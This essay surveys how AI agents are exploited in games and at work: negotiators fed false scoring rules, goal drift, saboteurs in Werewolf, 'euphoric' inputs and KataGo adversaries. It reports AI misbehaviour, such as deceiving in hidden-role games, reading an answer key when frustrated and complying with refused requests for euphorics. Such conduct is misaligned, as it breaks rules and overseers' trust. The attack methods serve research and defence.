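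GPT-5.2 averaged −13.10 points in the bargaining game, while the attacker averaged just under 40. Every deal shares out exactly 40 points, but the two averages add up to only 26, so the players must have reached a deal in 13 of the 20 games. GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 points per deal. It turned down more bad offers than the other models, but when it accepted one it lost about as much as they did.

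The attacker succeeded mostly by changing what its target believed about the game. In one bargaining message, it claimed that a player's profit was the total minus their share, so an offer of 25 was worth 75. In an auction, it posed as an official and announced that any bid above 3 would count as 0. In the public project, it said that only the first contribution was sure to register, so the target should go first and pay nearly everything. The targets still tried to maximise their profit, but they calculated it using the attacker's rules. Unlike the Go adversary, which had to find a false belief that KataGo already held, this attacker could create one with a sentence.

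Wang, Politi and colleagues stress that the attacker did not rely mainly on known methods of overriding a model's instructions. Their catalogue of the attacker's messages makes this less clear, because several kinds are disguised as system notices and contain instructions to disregard what the target was told earlier. But some of the profitable messages were ordinary hard bargaining, such as a low first offer with a deadline, and a filter for attacks would probably let those through.

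The researchers then tried to make the target models less exploitable. They selected the games with the worst results, had each target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put that list at the start of its instructions. In the bargaining game, GPT-5.2's average rose from −13.10 to 9.30 and GPT-OSS-120B's from −25.00 to 7.00. All six models ended with a profit, but none reached half of the 20 points that an equal split would have given them. In the auction, the attacker no longer won any games at a price of 5 or less.

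This was an easy test, because the repaired models faced the same attacker whose messages had produced the rules. When the attacker searched for new prompts in preliminary tests, most of the repaired models resisted them, but a minority needed further rounds of repair. A fixed check outside the model that refused any share below 30 would have prevented every loss in the bargaining game, though it would not have secured a fair share.

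An adversary can also train the attacking model instead of searching for a better prompt. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a 2026 experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a buyer against a language-model seller. After a phase of deadlock, the buyer learned to open with aggressive offers and then persuade the seller over several turns. This let it keep most of the gain without losing the deal.

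### Strange strategies from Wikipedia

The profit-seeking opponent refined a few prompts against one target. In the Microsoft study *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues instead generated a very large number of strategies, including some that human testers would be unlikely to think of.

In the first stage, a language model used a description of the game and one of 2,500 Wikipedia articles to write about 12 negotiating strategies, for a total of about 30,000 across all the articles. For example, an article on the mathematical functions inside neural networks led to a buyer who claims that the formula in its wallet cannot pay more than $3. In the second stage, GPT-5 played a buyer using one of these strategies to negotiate with a seller.

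The seller has ten coffee beans that are worth $4 each to it. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefits both. They have five turns. The researchers counted a loss whenever a player accepted a deal worse than walking away. A seller that sells all ten beans always makes a loss, because the buyer can pay at most $3 for each.

When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without the strategies, neither side made a loss. When the buyer used the strategies, GPT-5 made a loss as the seller in 0.5 percent of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1 percent.

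The rates for the two larger models are low, but they are averages over thousands of strategies that mostly failed. A real adversary would drop the failures and repeat whatever worked. If each of the 30,000 strategies ran once against GPT-5, a rate of 0.5 percent would mean about 150 successes. The study doesn't show how often those 150 would work again, which is the important question. The measure also ignores smaller losses. For example, it counts a seller as unharmed if the buyer talks the price down from $6 to $4.10.

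Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training mainly covers manipulation that works on people, so absurd stories fall outside it. In their experiments, the models handled extreme opening offers and appeals to authority well, but the profit-seeking attacker kept both among its tactics. Familiar kinds of manipulation may therefore still work when tuned to a particular model.

People use odd stories in practice too. Huang and colleagues cite a case from the Wall Street Journal in which journalists persuaded an AI running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss, partly by showing it forged documents.

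### Reading an opponent's habits

Language models can also exploit their opponents. In the card game Goofspiel, each player holds the cards 1 to 5. Prizes worth 1 to 5 points come up in random order, both players bid a card at the same time, and the higher card takes the prize. If one player always bids the card that equals the prize, an opponent who notices can bid one higher on the prizes worth 1 to 4, bid the 1 on the prize worth 5, and win by 10 points to 5.

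Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, present a method that helps a model find and use such habits without retraining it. Before each move, the model receives the recommendation of a strategy that is close to unexploitable, an estimate of the opponent's playing style, and sometimes a note on what it may have overlooked in similar positions. The estimate combines all the games so far with the latest ten:

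b = 0.85 × b(all games) + 0.15 × b(last ten games)

Here b is the probability that the opponent has a given style, such as greedy. If the whole history suggests 0.4 and the last ten games suggest 0.9, the model uses 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.475. It therefore responds to a change of style while still taking earlier games into account.

The researchers tested SAGE in 60 games of Goofspiel against each of six styles of opponent. A plain language model gained an average of 1.44 points a game and won 52.5 percent of games. With SAGE, it gained 2.74 points and won 69.7 percent. Removing the estimate of the opponent's style reduced the gain by 0.97 points a game, compared with 0.33 for removing the recommended strategy and 0.27 for removing the notes. In the other two games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the recommended strategy mattered most.

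An earlier method called Hypothetical Minds did slightly better than SAGE at Goofspiel, with 2.84 points, but it processed roughly a hundred times as much text. The test also suited SAGE, because most opponents had a fixed style and SAGE chooses from a list of such styles. Against a program that played close to the equilibrium strategy, SAGE lost 0.03 points a game, as expected when there is almost nothing to exploit. Chen and colleagues compared model sizes only within the Qwen3 family, so their results don't show how much SAGE would improve a leading model's play.

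Without such help, models often fail to benefit from what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating models information about what the other side wanted. The models described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the players' preferences did, which gives an opponent a reason to open with an extreme offer.

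A model that misjudges other parties is also easier to bait. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a model runs a simulated company that starts with $200,000. Some clients offer attractive rewards for tasks that take far more work than they claim. Half of the models accepted these tasks more often than they would have by choosing from the market at random. Only five of the twelve models made a profit.

### Games with hidden roles

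In bargaining, each side knows who its opponent is, but in Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. They remove one player each night, and during the day everyone talks and then votes to expel someone. The village's Seer can learn one player's role each night, and its Doctor can protect one player. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they match the remaining villagers in number. Among Us similarly has one or more impostors hidden in a crew that also has tasks to finish.

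Older models deceived one another in these games, but with little benefit. In *Among Them*, Idziejczak and colleagues (2025) ran 640 games based on Among Us between eight models and had another model label the persuasion techniques in the players' statements. The players used 22 of the 25 techniques. Impostors often used distraction (steering the discussion away from themselves), while crew members seldom did. Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often (correlation −0.24). This doesn't show that persuasion backfires, because a player under suspicion has more reason to argue. The model's labels also agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

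Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found much the same in 1,100 games played by Llama 3.2. Its impostors mostly made vague statements instead of lying outright. They did so more often under pressure, but this had no reliable effect on whether they won.

Impostors gave themselves away in 31 of the 640 games, for example by starting a message with "As Dave the impostor", and the crew noticed in only eight of those 31. The newest models would probably make both mistakes less often.

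Training makes persuasion more effective. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, trained a small model to rewrite a player's messages so that the next speaker would respond in a useful way. For each message, the player's main model lists three replies it would like to hear and three it would not. Another model estimates how likely each reply is after a given wording, and the reward is

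R = Σ ln P(wanted reply) − Σ ln P(unwanted reply)

Doubling the probability of a wanted reply or halving the probability of an unwanted one adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the reward. The formula does not take into account whether the message is true.

In 500 games of Werewolf, rewriting the messages of the best earlier agent raised its win rate from 72.8 to 84.2 percent on the werewolves' side and from 24.9 to 29.1 percent on the village side. Gains in two other hidden-role games were smaller, at three to four percentage points overall. The players ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

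The effect of training also varies widely between models. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes small models that learned to steer votes as the Minion, a player who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. Training raised the werewolf team's win rate by 48.0 percent with DeepSeek-7B and by 16.5 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 4 to 6 percent with three other models.

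A player can also harm its own team. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, changed one player's private goal in Werewolf without changing its role. A selfish player tried only to survive, and a saboteur tried to make its own team lose. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal, using four models that included Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-5 mini.

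When every player was loyal, the village won about 71 percent of games. One selfish player on the village side lowered this by an average of 13.75 percentage points, although with so few games, most of the individual drops could have been due to chance. Among selfish players, the Doctor did the most harm. With Gemma 4, it used 70.3 percent of its protection on itself when selfish and 15.3 percent when loyal. Yet selfish players did not survive significantly more often. Saboteurs did more damage than selfish players, especially as the Seer, whose information the others rely on. The largest drop in the village's win rate was 57 points.

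The other players mostly failed to identify the player with a different goal, even when the researchers prompted them to look for one. The three goals led to clearly different private reasoning, and saboteurs voted differently from loyal players, but the votes were secret and the public messages were much alike. An adversary who could rewrite one team member's instructions could therefore do a lot of harm before the team noticed.

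### Pressing a model to abandon its goal

An adversary without access to a model's instructions may still be able to persuade the model to stop following them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in a trading simulation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They had a model manage a portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. They then sent it news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, along with unrelated technical questions as distractions. None of these messages directly ordered the model to change its goal.

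The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal when it was under pressure. If the share fell from 80 percent to 60 percent, the drift was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by explaining how pension funds would benefit. Blunt demands caused less.

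In a harder version, the researchers instructed the model to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Drift was mostly much lower when the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, so the length of the text was not the main cause. They suspect the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour.

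Those models are now several generations old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds under the same kind of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over after 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Many of them continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

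In this simulation, persuasion alone therefore no longer worked on these models, but a misleading history still worked on many of them. An adversary who can edit the record an agent relies on may have more influence than one who can only send it messages. A strong model could also be misled this way by accident when it takes over a weaker model's unfinished work.

The two studies calculate drift differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the available measures as early and non-standardised.

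Drift also depends on what a model already values. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, instructed programming agents to favour one value over another and placed comments in the code that argued for the other value. GPT-5 mini was told to put speed ahead of an extra security check. When the comments raised security concerns, it broke that instruction in all ten runs by the ninth of twelve steps. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy when comments argued that full data would be more useful. Anyone who can add comments to the code could therefore override an agent's instructions by inventing a concern that the agent cares about, but would first need to know what that model values.

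## Can an AI be swayed by activities it prefers?

GPT-5 mini abandoned its instruction to favour speed when comments in the code raised security concerns, because it already valued security. An adversary who knew what an agent likes doing could similarly try offering it an activity it prefers to winning. This works only on an agent that has such preferences. A chess engine has none, since it plays when someone runs it and evaluates only chess moves.

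### Would an AI choose to play?

In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) asked whether an AI far more capable than people would play games. They think there is a significant chance that it would, though they accept that it might have outgrown games or might prefer opponents of its own kind.

An AI might want to play games because its designers built that wish into its objective, because it grew out of a general game-playing program and kept that program's drive, or because it began as a simulation of a human brain and kept the human liking for games. It might also play to learn. Many young animals practise fighting by playing, which trains them without the danger of a real fight, and an AI trying to improve itself could benefit in the same way.

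The argument from learning relies on a theory by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a system that maximizes its rate of learning chooses tasks it has partly mastered. Suppose an hour's practice would raise its win rate from 40 to 50 percent at one game, but would not help at a second game it already plays perfectly or a third that is far too hard for it. It would choose the first game, and move on once practice stopped helping.

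This is the most convincing of the reasons, because nobody has to design the AI to like games. An adversary could also exploit it, since a steady supply of new games at the right difficulty would keep such a system busy for as long as its objective rewarded only learning. But Isaksen and colleagues were reasoning by analogy with children, novices and animals, and had no system to test. They also ask why such an AI would play with people, and suggest that it might want to study the most advanced general intelligence on the planet apart from its own kind.

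### Measuring what a language model likes

Researchers can test part of this question with language models by offering a model a choice and recording its answer. In the largest test so far, *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety studied 56 models.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how the researchers generated conversations between users and models in more than 300 categories, from clerical chores to abuse. They put two of these conversations into a model's context, laid out as if the model had taken part in both, though it had taken part in neither. They then asked which one "made you more happy / less sad", and the model had to answer A or B.

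From many such answers, the researchers gave each conversation a score μ and a spread σ, which measures how much the model's valuation of it varies. In the standard form of this method, the chance that the model picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ turns a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. The researchers also located a zero point, which separates the experiences a model treats as good from those it treats as bad. These are some of the scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

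| Activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection, such as a user sharing good news | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Formatting data | +0.50 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Writing low-quality text to attract search engines | −1.17 |
| Talking to a user in crisis | −1.34 |
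| Facing a user who tries to get past its safeguards | −1.63 |

An adversary would care more about how strongly the model prefers one activity to another than about the order of its preferences. If every spread were 1, the model would pick creative work over a tedious task 88 percent of the time, making creative work a fairly dependable lure, but it would pick coding over formatting data only 56 percent of the time. The often-repeated finding that the model likes a user's attack on its safeguards even less than a user's crisis would mean that it picks the crisis only 58 percent of the time. The list doesn't include playing games, and creative work is the closest activity on it.

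The scores predicted 84.6 percent of the choices made by twelve models with public weights, where guessing would get half right. A simple program that read the models' internal activity predicted 82.9 percent. Larger models chose more consistently than smaller ones.

The researchers then compared the scores with two other measures. First, models rated how happy a conversation had made them on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the choices, so each measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Second, the researchers gave models a tool that ended the conversation. Models used it more in conversations with low scores, although Williams notes that this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others.

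### Euphorics

Ordinary activities are mild bait. The researchers also searched for the strongest bait they could find. They optimised inputs until a model preferred them to almost anything else, and called these inputs euphorics.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, explains how this worked for images. The researchers started with a 256-by-256-pixel square of random noise and calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's preference for the image. They adjusted all the pixels in the direction that raised it and repeated this 500 times. For one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the preference score rose from about −2 to about +4.5, where it levelled off. It passed the score of the best natural image around step 75. Lin and colleagues altered images in a similar way to steer Atari agents, but the aim here was to produce an image the model preferred.

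The finished images still look like static to a person, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a baby, or a Buddha in a garden. When the researchers had models rank images alongside 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 percent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to write euphoric text, meaning text that a model would choose in a hypothetical comparison. One example describes sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Models chose such a text over saving a human life, in settings that the Center for AI Safety itself calls contrived. This is less alarming if a model takes the question to be which experience is more pleasant, since the scene in the text is a reasonable answer to that.

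The optimisation used only A-or-B choices, but other measures also changed. Models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images weren't simply confusing the models. The researchers could also reverse the method to produce inputs that models avoid, but they advise others against pursuing this without wide agreement, in case the models have feelings.

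The main limitation for an adversary is that an image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another. Optimising the image also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the owner of a closed model doesn't share. An adversary could in principle avoid needing that access by finding effective text through trial and error, which requires only the model's choices, much as the profit-seeking negotiator needed only its own profit.

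### The repeated-choice test

High scores don't show that a model would seek out these images, so the researchers gave models four options that looked identical. Each led to a different pool of images: euphoric, pleasant and natural, unpleasant and natural, or optimised to be disliked. Models weren't told which was which. They had to try each option once and could then choose freely.

A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric option 25 percent of the time. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked it 61 percent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 percent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 percent. The models learned from what they saw which option led to the euphoric images, and they kept choosing it.

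The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* calls this "addiction-like behavior". Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, goes further and writes of human-like levels of addiction, which is too strong. Addiction is mostly about what a person gives up, and a model gave up nothing by choosing the euphoric option because the options differed only in their images. The "drug" tile in Prasad's experiment imitated addiction better in this respect, because agents that stayed on it were not collecting the reward at the goal.

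Simple repetition may also have raised the percentages. Language models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, as Arike and colleagues suspected in the trading simulation, so a model that has chosen the same option several times may keep choosing it. This could explain why three models stayed with the euphoric option so steadily, but not why all three settled on it in the first place.

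Gioino also reports that models became slightly more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse when researchers promised them more euphorics.

### Giving up points for pleasure

An earlier experiment did make the choice a trade-off. Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowed a method from animal research that tests how much cold an animal will put up with for better food. In their one-move game, the model is told to maximise points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. All nine models picked 3 in each of 50 plain games.

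The researchers then added a sentence to the rules, stating either that picking 3 also brought a momentary feeling of pain or that picking 2 brought a momentary feeling of pleasure. They varied the stated strength from 1 to 10, or in words from "extremely mild" upwards, and ran every variation 50 times. The pain and pleasure existed only as descriptions in the rules.

Four of the nine models made a clear trade-off in at least one version, meaning they mostly stopped picking 3 once the stated feeling was strong enough. For GPT-4o, a typical case, each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.2. If it picked 3 in 90 percent of games at one level of pain, it would do so in 64 percent at the next level and 26 percent at the one after that.

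The models differed in what moved them:

- Command R+ gave up points both to avoid pain and to gain pleasure, on both scales.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but almost never for pleasure.
- GPT-4o mini made a full switch only for pleasure, and only when the strength was in words.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was, and mostly preferred points to pleasure however strong it was.

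Keeling and colleagues were looking for graded responses, because a creature that weighs pain against other things responds that way. But the ungraded response of the two Google models makes them easier to exploit. An opponent who could add a sentence to the rules would need only the mildest threat to lower their score from 3 points to 2.

Some answers were also odd. Command R+ went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78 percent of games with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8 percent of games with "excruciating" pain, which is supposed to be worse. These swings look more like reactions to particular words than a steady dislike of pain.

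It's also unclear whether the experiment measures models' preferences or how they interpret instructions. A single user message set the goal of scoring points and then, after a "however", mentioned the pain, so a model might reasonably infer that the user wanted it to take the pain into account. Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some models have a fairly detailed idea of how pain and pleasure affect choices, and they don't present the game as a test of whether models feel anything. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would play.

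### Real preference or trained manner?

Most of the debate about the Center for AI Safety's study is over whether the choices reflect anything beyond training. Developers reward models for answers that people find helpful and emotionally appropriate, so a model may have learned to sound grateful when a user thanks it and distressed when a user attacks it. The very low score for attacks on a model's safeguards fits this explanation, since developers repeatedly train models to refuse such attacks.

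According to Gioino, Ren accepts that the study can't rule out imitation, but points to traits that no laboratory is known to train for, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. That is weak evidence against imitation, because impatience about money is common in the human writing that models learn from.

Williams's more specific objection is that asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, and may lead it to play a character with feelings. An actor can keep careful track of a character's pain without feeling any. Williams also questions the conversation-ending tool, because a model's judgement that a conversation is inappropriate might cause it both to end the conversation and to report that it was unpleasant.

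Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Williams describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked which tasks it preferred. Shifting the activity along that direction made Gemma-3-27B choose tasks it would otherwise have passed over. But the same intervention had no effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the signal from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the signal is at most part of what produces them. The preferences also changed with the character the model was playing, so an adversary's bait could fail if an operator had given the model a different personality from the one the adversary tested.

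Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the study was a good reason to take the question of AI welfare seriously, but not yet to take the models' apparent feelings literally. He sees a risk that people will treat the assistant's apparent interests as strong evidence that the system is conscious. He also sees a risk that they will look after the assistant character and miss whatever might be good or bad for the system behind it.

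Much of this debate matters little to someone who wants to exploit a model, though. A trained tendency that reliably determines which option the model picks is as useful to an adversary as a felt desire. The adversary needs to know whether the model makes the same choices outside the laboratory, with a real task at stake, and this is the question with the least evidence.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reviewed ten studies and experiments on welfare-like states in models, including their own, and found that states arising from ordinary inputs were weaker than those produced by editing a model's internal activity. In one case, models that had almost never chosen a harmful option chose it in 25 to 75 percent of trials after researchers edited a signal associated with pain. When the conversation alone raised the same signal, the model never chose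 the harmful option. An outsider who can only send messages therefore has much less influence than the strongest laboratory results suggest.

Jhaveri and colleagues found that messages can change a model's behavior without any editing of its internal activity. When they repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, it expressed more frustration and became more likely to break the rules. The share of runs in which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. This is among the most practical findings in the group because any opponent or user can reject a model's answers. The effect depends on the model's dislike of failing rather than on anything it enjoys. The researchers call their results preliminary, and further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking.

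### Lures for agents at work

Language models now also browse the web and use computers on people's behalf, which gives anyone who publishes a page a chance to influence them. Images are the clearest case in which a preference alone can sway a model. Agents compare images as well as text when deciding what to click, recommend or buy, and *Visual Persuasion* tested whether editing those images changes what they choose. In the repeated version of the method, models acting as judges suggest improvements to an image, another model turns these into editing instructions, and an image generator carries them out. The judges then review the new image, and the process repeats for several rounds.

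Models were more likely to choose the edited images than the originals in all four kinds of decision tested. One round of editing had a large effect, and further rounds usually increased it. The researchers also compared the final images from three ways of running the process. Qwen-VL 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 Mini come from different companies, but all three favored the same method, choosing its images about 77 percent of the time. They chose images from the weakest method 13 to 19 percent of the time.

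These images look better to the model, as a well-lit product photograph looks better to a shopper. They contain no orders to the agent and no false claims about the rules. The method is also much closer to ordinary marketing than euphorics are, because the seller needs no access to the model's internals and benefits from a small shift in an agent's choices if thousands of agents visit the page.

Most other lures that worry security researchers rely on agents treating what they read as instructions. Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* (2026) classifies ways web content can be designed to mislead a visiting agent, including text that machines read but people don't see, wording that biases the agent's reasoning, and false material that ends up in its memory. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, lists AI agent clickbait, in which deceptive pages get a browsing agent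 to click, copy or visit something its user never wanted. Security researchers have also misled AI browsers by presenting a task as a game.

That last case is better evidence that AI models accept what they are told about their situation than that they like games. If an agent believes it is playing a game, it treats actions that would otherwise look wrong as moves in the game. The profit-seeking negotiator's targets made the same mistake when they believed its claim that the scoring had changed.

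One way to separate the two kinds of lure is to delete everything on a page that addresses the agent or describes its task, and see whether the lure still works. An edited product picture would still work, but a hidden instruction or a claim that the page is a game would not. By this standard, *Visual Persuasion* is the only one of these examples that concerns preferences, and most of the known danger to deployed agents comes from instruction-following and false beliefs. The Center for AI Safety's experiments do concern preferences, but they took place in artificial settings, and Keeling and colleagues' game falls somewhere between the two.

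Defenders can also set traps for AI agents that break into computer systems. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (USENIX Security 2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky exploited the weaknesses of language models by planting decoys and misleading text in the systems under attack, to make an agent that read them waste its effort, reveal itself or stop.

Some of these traps work because the attacking agent treats the planted text as instructions. The decoys work through its objective. An agent looking for passwords will open a file that seems to contain some, whether or not it has any preferences of its own, so the file works much like the reappearing coin. The attacking agent can't avoid reading what the defender has planted, because it has to read the system to find a way in.

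## Which defences work, and what would an unexploitable player be?

The best-documented attempt to repair an exploitable agent involved the Go program KataGo. Conditions were favourable because KataGo's opponents can only place stones or pass, it already played ordinary Go far better than people do, and a Go player can easily teach a novice how to answer the ring attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. All three stopped or nearly stopped the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries beat every repaired program.

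The table gives the computing used to train each adversary, including any older adversary it started from, as a share of the computing used to train its victim.

| Repaired program | New adversary's method | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
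| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, adversary from the same series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer-based program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

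### Practising on attack positions

David Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new examples. These games gave the network practice that ordinary self-play had not provided. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary.

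The researchers then resumed training the adversary against the repaired program. After five months of practice on ring positions, KataGo lost 47 percent of its games to the retrained adversary at 4,096 simulations a move. After a year of practice, it lost 65 percent to the next adversary. Wu added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, but another adversary beat the May version by building a larger, oblong ring.

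Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten several programs with the original attack, also learned the new ones. He failed more than 20 times before his attack on the December 2023 version worked. According to the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, he won by distracting KataGo. His moves threatened to cut off and capture the tail of the ring, which any player would want to do, while filling the ring's liberties. KataGo kept playing elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring. With the larger ring, he needed only three attempts to beat a version using eight times as much search.

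### The gift attack

One new adversary found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. To encourage it to explore, the researchers started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings.

In the gift attack, KataGo adds a stone to another of its own where the adversary can capture both. The adversary captures them with one stone. KataGo would normally take that stone back, but doing so would restore the board to its state before the gift. The superko rule forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, so KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, which saves a group that should have died.

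In one game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning reached 98 percent by move 24. Around move 206 it began offering pairs of stones, at first harmlessly. Move 263 gave the adversary an eye that made further offers dangerous, but KataGo offered more pairs at moves 344 and 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

Wu explained the blunder in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, where the gift is harmless because the moves occur in a different order and superko doesn't apply. When he changed the superko rule in the dangerous positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters.

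The gift attack exploits a mistake only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring mistake. Pelrine made the attack work when KataGo used one simulation per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 simulations failed. The trained adversary still won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations, well above the 64 at which the researchers estimate KataGo becomes superhuman.

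### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-written positions cover only attacks that somebody has thought of, so the researchers automated the process. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

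In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of its games at 256 simulations a move against the adversary it was practising on. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, but the next adversary usually found a new variation. All the variations used rings, and differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against each variation equally easily, but for KataGo's network they were almost new problems.

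After the ninth round, the last adversary in the series still won 42 percent of its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 percent at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. Another, which passes for several moves at the start, won 91.5 percent at 512 and 5 percent at 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*. Retraining therefore considerably increased the compute needed to attack KataGo when it searches deeply. The original adversary took 2,223 chip-days (days on one V100 chip) and won 97 percent at 4,096 simulations. The last adversary in the series took 7,337 chip-days, counting everything it inherited, and won 59 percent.

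The repair also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With both sides using 4,096 simulations per move, the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66 percent of games. Wu used a much smaller share of attack games, partly because most KataGo users want the strongest player at ordinary Go.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, and that this gives the wrong count when the stones form a ring. In a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. If local processing caused the mistake, a transformer might avoid it.

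The researchers trained a transformer through self-play for 563 chip-days. They estimate that it matched the strongest professionals when using 32,768 simulations per move. *Vision transformer* describes three test games against professionals. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, lost to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated opening pattern, and beat Li in a rematch in which he agreed to avoid that pattern.

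The original ring adversary, without further training, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 simulations. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 percent at 65,536 simulations. This second attack took almost five times as much compute as training the transformer, so it is little evidence of how easily such a program can be beaten. It does show that changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays copies of itself has little reason to learn about rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

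### Why the repairs stay narrow

Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, also explains why ring positions are so hard to cover. A ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture an outside group before that group captures it. Ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring, and real positions have more than ten. Ordinary groups vary just as much, but self-play explores them thoroughly. KataGo's network doesn't transfer enough of what it learns about ordinary groups to rings, so many gaps remain. An adversary needs to find only one of them, and then has no reason to look for the others.

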